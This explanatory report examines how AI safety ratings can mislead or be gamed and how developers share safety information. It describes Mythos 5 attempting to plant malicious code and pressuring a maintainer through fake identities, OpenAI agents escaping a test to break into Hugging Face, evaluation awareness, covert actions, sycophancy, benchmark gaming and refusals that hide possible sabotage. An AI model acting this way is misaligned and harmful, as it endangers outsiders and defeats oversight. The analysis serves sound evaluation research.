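If the argument for competition is right, rivals should copy burdensome safety practices and keep them when they become inconvenient. The record on copying is mixed. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and Meta and xAI came later. That fits the argument well, although governments were pushing for the same thing at the Seoul summit. Interpretability research has also spread, but Chris Olah, who leads that work at Anthropic, previously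 did it at OpenAI, so it isn't clear which company copied the other.

Other practices haven't spread. In July 2026 Anthropic was the only company in the index that published both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a description of how its models should behave. Anthropic has also abandoned some of its own good practices, including the user trials for biological risks. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for not training on users' data, but by December it was criticising the company for training on people's conversations by default.

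Companies also copied one another in loosening restrictions. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed bans on military use of their models. Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and lost a contract because of them, as described below.

### The weakened pledges to pause

The retreat that matters most for the theory concerns the promise to stop. Early safety frameworks told the public that if a model came close to certain dangers before the safeguards were ready, the developer would pause, whatever its rivals did. The institute's reviewers found that four companies had since weakened this promise:

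- Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind effectively dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also backed away from its commitments.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause saying it may relax its safety rules if competitors relax theirs. Such an announcement makes it harder for other developers to keep unconditional promises. Anthropic changed its own policy in early 2026, a retreat that one reviewer judged had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

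Companies have a serious argument for such conditions. If a careful developer stops and a careless one overtakes it, the careful one loses its influence and the world may be no safer. Gan's model of the race, described earlier, partly supports this, since one developer slowing down alone reduced the risk, but far less than a rule binding all three. But when every company's promise depends on the others, each can use another company's actions as a reason to continue.

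In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on other developers stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify, and no company has agreed to go first.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the Future of Life Institute's panel, thinks companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe, according to the institute's materials. His claim goes further than the companies' frameworks, which allow a company to relax its rules but don't commit it to doing so.

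The ratings did little to discourage companies from weakening their safety pledges. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the company weakened its pledge in that period. Reviewers credited the framework with other strengths, including clearer definitions and outside reviews of its risk reports. Meta's framework grade also rose, OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. Some of the pledges had changed before the December edition, so its grades may already have reflected those changes. Still, the grades alone gave companies no strong reason to keep a burdensome pledge.

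The "race to the top" therefore explains the spread of safety frameworks better than the later changes to their contents. It seems to work for practices that demand little of a company or help it sell its models, but it has so far failed to hold companies to promises that might make them lose their lead.

### Do customers, investors or staff care about the ratings?

A rating can influence a company through its customers, investors and employees, but there is no good evidence yet that many of them act on AI safety ratings.

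Some business customers want safer models. Nvidia and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis draw up a list of the risks that businesses face from AI models, and more than twenty other companies, including the security firm CrowdStrike, supported the work. Companies don't usually spend time on such lists unless they expect to use them. But Artificial Analysis's index is only a few days old, so we don't yet know whether business customers will pay more for a model with a higher score.

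Other explanations account for Anthropic's commercial success at least as well as customer demand for safety does. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in business use of language models. It attributed this mainly to how well Anthropic's models performed, especially at writing code. Because Anthropic had both the best safety grade and some of the best models, we can't tell from its sales how much customers valued the grade.

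A high safety grade does not help a developer sell to customers who object to the restrictions that earned the grade. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model. Anthropic refused because of its concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

Investors have shown even less interest. In January 2026, a month after receiving a D, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its investors may have known about the grade and thought it unimportant, or expected rules that would affect every developer equally. A poor grade therefore doesn't always keep investors away, though one case can't show that grades never matter to them.

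Staff are probably the most attentive of the three groups. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. In July 2025 the institute was still urging OpenAI to rebuild the safety teams it had lost. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported that year that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. Pay, each company's prospects and the appeal of the work could explain much of that difference.

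Leike left before the first AI Safety Index came out. People who work at a developer, or know someone who does, have better information than an outside panel reading published documents, so they may have little use for the panel's grades. Staff could still put pressure on a company over safety. Surgeons in Pennsylvania, for example, seem to have responded to what their colleagues could see. A rating would add to that pressure mainly by giving employees something to quote when they argue with their managers, which may be what Tegmark meant by internal discussions.

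Buyers also have more reason to care about some ratings than others. A business that lets an agent work on its files will suffer if the agent deletes one and conceals the deletion, so it has good reason to check Gray Swan's figures on cheating. It has much less reason to check FAR.AI's prices, which measure a risk that falls mostly on outsiders, as Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores did. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require a minimum level of safeguards in the models they buy, which would give developers at least one large customer with a reason to care about harm to outsiders.

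## How can an AI safety rating mislead or be gamed?

A high safety rating can mislead if the test misses the real danger, if the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, or if the developer has trained it on the test questions. Ratings of companies also depend on what those companies choose to reveal. Even with honest companies and well-designed tests, thousands of runs without a failure can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

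Each of these problems can be partly fixed, but every fix has a drawback. For example, hidden tests are harder to game, but outsiders can't check whether they are any good.

### Tests that miss the danger

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Crash tests do fairly well, since researchers have compared their results with road deaths. A quiz on true and false statements is a poor test of an AI model's honesty, because an honest model may not know the answers and a model can lie even when it knows them.

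In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues scored a range of models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those general capability scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. On many of the safety benchmarks, the more capable models did better. A developer could therefore present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety, which the researchers called "safetywashing". These benchmarks may still measure something useful, but a buyer learns little from them that a capability score wouldn't show.

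Later tests try harder to separate safety from capability. In 2025 some of the same researchers published MASK, which first establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to say otherwise. Larger models were more accurate but weren't more honest. Artificial Analysis plots its new safety index against a measure of models' intelligence, so readers can check whether safety scores merely track intelligence. The Future of Life Institute still uses several broad safety benchmarks in its grades but warns that they probably understate the harm AI does. The benchmarks leave out self-harm linked to chatbots, for instance.

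Tests of dangerous abilities can miss the danger too. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that existing tests covered only basic skills. He thought they were very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

A test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed how much the test environment matters. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It had deliberately left their internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the worst run, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.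 According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a replay of the incident. The researchers recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code, this time without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

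After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it keep working, it attacked every time, even after 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a question-based safety test for a judgment it didn't act on. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. For three of those five, though, the researchers found no clear gap when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

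Testing models in realistic surroundings is the obvious remedy, but AISI's realistic test put people at risk. AISI (2026) now says a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It has tightened controls on internet access, which makes testing safer but may give a model more clues that it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A capable AI model can learn this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test.

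Järviniemi and colleagues looked for this in a second experiment. They put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they held back when they did:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
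| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but a buyer should not trust them equally. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where the obstacles were smaller.

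Anthropic's models seem to have improved from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% or less for the models released afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this improvement is real, because the later models raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test (a test of whether they act as their developers intend) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

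Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that concludes its target is simulated may attack because it sees no harm in doing so. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may overstate what it would do in a real challenge.

Testers can't ignore such attacks, however, because Mythos 5 described its real target as simulated during the July incident. Its justifications were often poor. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

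Anthropic also looks for evaluation awareness in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the company's latest figures. During an automated audit, an investigator uses tools that read this activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 2% for Mythos 5, which counts only what the model wrote in its reasoning.

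The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That effect matters more to a rating than the 43% figure, because a score is still informative if the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises the test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that some of the drop came from the model recognising the tests.

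More realistic tests should help, but realism is hard to achieve. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its replay because the model so often treated the set-up as a simulation in its reasoning. Testers also need to see a model's full reasoning, and ideally its internal activity, to know how far they can trust a good result. AISI had full access to the reasoning of every model it tested, but public raters who use a model through its ordinary service may not have that access, so they could publish a reassuring score without knowing that the model had recognised the test.

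### Tuning, selecting and refusing too much

A developer that knows a safety test's questions can train a model to pass them without making it safer in general. Slater told Axios that Armadin's agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, thanks to extra training and human expertise. Some of that was presumably real skill. Armadin also sells security testing, so Slater has a reason to belittle public tests. But if a small company can beat those benchmarks in a month, a large developer could probably do the same with a public set of safety questions.

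Developers can also raise a published score by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a company tests ten equally safe versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down by about three points (one standard deviation). If it publishes only the best result, that score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, even if every test was run honestly.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tried 27 versions of its models on Arena's chatbot ranking, which measures popularity, before releasing Llama 4. A developer could do the same with any safety rating that allows private attempts.

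A rater can make it harder for developers to tune models to its test by keeping the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes or bias. The secrecy also weakens with use, because a rater testing a closed model usually has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Changing the questions regularly reduces this risk, but good questions are expensive to write, and scores from different years are no longer comparable unless the rater retests older models on the new questions.

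To keep developers from selecting favorable results, a rater could require that they name in advance the version they are entering and that every result be published. Developers might then do less testing of their own and find fewer faults before release.

A model can also earn marks by refusing too much. Artificial Analysis counters this by giving each model both harmful and harmless requests about the same type of harm. A model that refuses anything to do with hacking, for instance, loses marks on the harmless hacking questions.

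How well this works depends on how much extra weight the index gives to refusals. If correct refusals counted double, a model that refused everything would score 67, well below the 85 scored by a model that handled 85% of harmful and 85% of harmless requests correctly. But it would still beat a model that refused 55% of harmful requests and answered 85% of harmless ones, which would score 65. That ranking might suit someone worried about chemical weapons, but not a business that needs its questions answered.

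The index also covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It therefore doesn't measure how well a model handles harder cases, such as a request for attack code that could come from a criminal or from someone testing their own company's defences.

Refusals can also make other tests harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models tested, but two of them often refused the work. A model that declines a task has no chance to sabotage it, so its clean record is weaker evidence of safety. AISI also warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

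### The argument over perplexity

Sometimes a developer would benefit from a model looking weaker than it is. This became an issue in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed how to measure the capability of each other's models. The measure, perplexity, isn't a safety rating, but developers could use it to decide when to stop and improve their safety work.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it on November 22. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published OpenAI's own figures although they would help competitors judge its progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model processes text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens, then

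loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Both fall as the model's predictions improve.

Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. Pachocki wants them to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they wouldn't cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects the next models to be even better at recognising tests, which would make the usual checks less reliable.

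Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details.

Kaplan objects that a developer could easily get round the limit by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, even if the model is extremely capable.

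Anyone would notice that trick, but a developer could find subtler ones. Even honest developers are hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 4, its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference. Larsen and colleagues also think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of test texts.

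Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which rewards teach a model to solve problems and write code. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also fears that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

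Other evidence supports the point about later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (confidence interval 35–75%). If the same is true of closed models, which is uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

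To prevent gaming, Larsen and colleagues suggest having technical auditors read a developer's training code and data. The auditors could also give a model extra training to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Developers would have to show outsiders some of their most valuable secrets, and the auditors might struggle to say what counts as gaming, since a developer could have a good reason to change how it divides up text, for example. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would help, because people would probably notice the worst abuses and could then improve the rules.

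Kaplan would track several measures besides loss, including a model's capability after all its training and its ability to evade monitoring. Several measures should be harder to game than one, although models that can tell when they are being tested could distort some of these too.

### What companies choose to reveal

Auditors with that kind of access could also check companies' safety practices, which public raters mostly have to take on trust. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. When a company publishes little about its safety work, the institute can't easily tell whether the company is careless or just secretive.

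A safety rating can miss important work that companies disclose little about. They rarely reveal how much they spend protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, so the institute can't grade that spending. The institute also concedes that its focus on documents may undervalue a company's safety culture.

These gaps can make a grade too low, because a company gets no credit for excellent security it keeps secret, or too high, because a company may get credit for an impressive policy it publishes and then ignores. American nursing homes exploited similar trust by overstating their staffing. The institute has reported no such deception by an AI developer, but it would have trouble detecting any.

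A survey can fill some of the gaps if companies answer it, but the information still comes from the companies. The 2026 edition, for example, asks them to report any financial or governance ties to the outside organisations that test their models, since an evaluator that depends on a developer for income may hesitate to criticise it.

Access for independent evaluators would be a stronger check. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how the company develops its models. This could make ratings more reliable, depending on whether the evaluators can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes.

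More access also means more people who could leak a developer's secrets, so it usually comes with restrictions. For the replay of the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that only a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. The public therefore has to trust the evaluator, which is better than trusting the company alone. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, another evaluator, so that someone else can check its conclusions.

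### Failures too rare to count

Even a completely honest developer and a perfectly realistic test would leave a statistical problem. If a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials with no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in n.

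If a model passes all 1,000 trials of a test, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.3%, or about 1 in 333. We can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 500, because a model with that rate would still have a 13.5% chance of passing every trial. Ruling out 1 in 500 would take about 1,500 trials without a failure, and ruling out one in a million would take about three million. At $10 a trial, three million trials would cost $30 million for one model and one kind of failure.

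Small failure rates matter because people use these models so much. If a model fails once in 500 tasks and carries out ten million tasks a week, it fails 20,000 times a week. Most of those failures might be harmless, but a single failure of some kinds could be catastrophic.

Opus 5.5 made no attacks in AISI's hacking challenges, but its true attack rate could still be above zero. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies that AISI ran it nearly 300 times or more. If Opus 5.5 also had 300 runs, seeing no attacks would put its true rate below about 1%. But there were only 100 different scenarios, and repeated runs of one scenario aren't fully independent. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, there would effectively be only 100 trials, and the limit would rise to 3%.

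The rule also depends on the tests resembling real use. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of the simulated challenges and in all the edited replays of the July incident except those that included an instruction not to attack. Neither rate measures how often it would attack during ordinary office work, where opportunities might never arise or might be easier to exploit.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence further. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 1,000 trials without a failure, only 100 show how it acts when it believes nobody is testing it, and the evaluator may not know which 100. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is therefore 3% instead of 0.3%.

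The steps that lead up to a failure happen more often than the failure itself, so counting them provides more data. AISI did this by dividing the attacks into five stages, from investigating an outside target to delivering malicious code. All eight models frequently investigated outside targets, but they delivered the code at rates ranging from 0% to 60%. The first stage therefore did little to distinguish dangerous models from safer ones, much as minor incidents failed to predict airline deaths.

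Testers can also search deliberately for situations in which a model fails. AISI wants better ways to do this that keep the tests realistic. A search can find a dangerous weakness in far fewer trials than waiting for a failure to turn up, but it doesn't show how often that weakness would matter in ordinary use. If the search finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the testers may not have looked in the right place.

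## What do AI developers already share, and what stops them sharing more?

The leading AI developers already tell one another about jailbreaks, attackers and dangerous capabilities, mostly in private. Nobody has published figures showing that this makes models safer. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle mainly when companies want to agree to slow down or stop development. For everyday sharing, trade secrets and the danger of the information itself are probably bigger obstacles. Outsiders who find a flaw often have no safe way to report it.

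### The Frontier Model Forum

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, and threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them. It also covers "capabilities of concern", such as helping to make biological weapons or acting without human direction.

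The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year later, reports that members have shared all these kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum has used some of it to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

The public knows much less about this pool than about aviation's. The FAA has published how many airlines belong to ASIAS and what share of flights they cover. The Forum says sharing has helped its members improve their safety and security, but it does not say how many reports there have been or how long flaws took to fix, and it gives no example of a fix.

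The pool also leaves out some of the companies that might need it most. Felstead's list includes no Chinese developers, and it omits xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It will have to decide what non-members must contribute in return, or they could free ride on the members' work.

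### Two rivals test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. They relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that these wouldn't block the tests.

OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. They refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions, which kept them from inventing some answers but made them less useful. In tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned before answering.

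The transcripts showed things a score would have missed. In one, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to trick it into revealing a password and worked out that it should return nothing, but then gave away the password while explaining why.

Anthropic's tests raised concerns about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with misuse. Anthropic also found that every model it tested except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, telling users what they wanted to hear, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

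It isn't clear that either company learned much it could use. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. GPT-5 improved in several of these areas, but OpenAI released it before the results came out, so the published findings can't explain those improvements. OpenAI did see value in Anthropic's tests of how models behave in unusual situations, such as whether they would report wrongdoing.

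The results don't work well as a ranking either. For one test, OpenAI's staff gave Claude prompts they had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so Claude might have had other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In one jailbreak test, Claude appeared to do worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the automatic grader.

Both companies tested only models already on the market, so customers were already using any model in which the rival found a flaw. In eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, Anthropic said it expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing. But a year later, in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies had come close to an agreement to do more of it.

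### Published research and the cryptography warning

Developers share some safety research by publishing it. In 2025, for example, researchers from several rival companies wrote a paper on monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They argued that reading this reasoning can reveal when a model plans to misbehave, but that changes in how companies train models could easily make this kind of monitoring impossible. A published paper reaches companies outside the Forum, and independent researchers can check it.

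Publication is a bad way to share a method of attack. When OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government first. In a joint statement published by Anthropic, they say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. Both are also strengthening safeguards on their models, including the models they use internally, to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks of this kind.

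This seems a reasonable way to divide the information. A bank doesn't need to know how an attack works to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and the newer government-recommended standards don't share the weaknesses. But the companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't check how promptly either company reported its findings, or whether one could have warned the other months earlier.

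### What the law requires developers to report

Governments have begun to require reports of serious incidents:

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services, or for urgent cases an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
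| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act, which are compulsory for the most capable models. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

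These rules cover different events from confidential near-miss reporting, such as the FAA's programmes for pilots. California mostly defines a critical safety incident as an event that has already killed or injured someone or caused a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not have met California's definition. The EU code would be more likely to apply because it covers serious cyberattacks even if nobody is hurt.

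California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report and, unlike the FAA's programmes, doesn't protect the company from the consequences of what it reports. That is reasonable for serious harm, since companies shouldn't be able to escape liability by reporting it, but it gives them little reason to volunteer a minor failure that nobody else has noticed.

The reports also don't go to other developers, who could learn the most from them. In its slides, the Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as one-way, typically from industry to an authority. California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Its emergency office must publish an anonymised summary once a year from 2027, but a rival could release a model with the same fault before the summary appears.

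Developers can also brief officials informally about a new capability or early test results. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) wants clearer legal protections for companies that do this.

### Did the lessons of summer 2026 reach other developers?

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. AISI's incident with Mythos 5 happened in the same month. The models came from different companies, but in both cases a test put outsiders at risk.

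The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI privately warned other developers before it disclosed the break-in. A warning through the Forum might not have helped AISI, because AISI is a government body and the Forum's agreement covers its member companies. It's also unclear whether the agreement covers accidents. A company could report the break-in as evidence of a dangerous capability, but the published categories don't mention mistakes in setting up or supervising tests, which are what other testers most needed to hear about.

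OpenAI's public disclosure could reach everyone at once, but the details took longer. OpenAI published its report on the hack in late August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. METR, an independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate, published its findings at about the same time. AISI published its account of the Mythos 5 test in October.

A few weeks is quick for an accident investigation, but developers run tests every day, so a short early warning would have been useful to them. It needed to say only that agents had escaped from a test with internet access, and how. It is not known whether developers received one privately. If they did, it evidently didn't prevent the second incident, though the two incidents may have happened too close together for any warning to arrive in time.

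### When sharing might break antitrust law

Developers often name antitrust law as a reason for caution. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which means weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

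Most safety work should fall under antitrust law's rule of reason. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that well-drafted projects could qualify under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which protects joint research, including experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. If a court still ruled against the companies, they would pay actual damages instead of triple damages.

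The risk is greater when an agreement affects what companies sell or what they charge. Suppose two developers agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both could afford more safety research. Felstead warns that a court could rule this illegal automatically, however good their intentions.

A joint pause is the hardest case. Felstead examines four versions, first proposed by Alaga and Schuett in 2023:

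| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure | Low, because the companies have made no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a danger test | Considerable, because a court could see an agreement to restrict output |
| Developers sign separate contracts with one auditor, and all pause when it finds a dangerous model | Still risky, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
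| A law requires them to pause | None |

If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used contracts to arrange the conditional pause they say they would support, the arrangement would look much like the second or third version. The legal worry is well founded for this kind of cooperation.

Felstead suggests several remedies. Congress could amend the joint-research law to allow temporary pauses when a specific danger appears, since the law currently excludes agreements to restrict output. It could also copy or extend the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. They could state plainly in the new version which kinds of safety work are acceptable.

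Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan before they carry it out. Felstead considers this more burdensome than general guidance, but it needs no new law, and companies that say antitrust is holding them back could use it to find out whether that is true.

Developers may fear prosecution more than the risk warrants. Felstead suggests that this fear could explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models, but a wish to keep unreleased products secret would explain that choice just as well. The Forum's channel, the tests and the cryptography statement all went ahead without the proposed reforms.

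Regulators have good reason to watch technical cooperation between rivals. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had used technical meetings with Daimler to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers could misuse safety meetings in the same way, by agreeing not to offer stronger safeguards than one another.

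### Trade secrets and dangerous information

Developers can find it hard to share safety knowledge without revealing how their models work. For instance, developers that want to keep their models' reasoning readable may need to agree not to use designs that would hide it. To negotiate that agreement, they have to tell each other something about the designs they are considering, which are among their most valuable secrets. Letting a rival test an unreleased model also shows the rival how capable the model is and roughly when it will be released.

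A company can remove some details before it shares a document, or give the full version only to an evaluator that both sides trust. But a warning without technical details may be too vague to act on, and an evaluator with access to several companies' secrets becomes an attractive target for spies.

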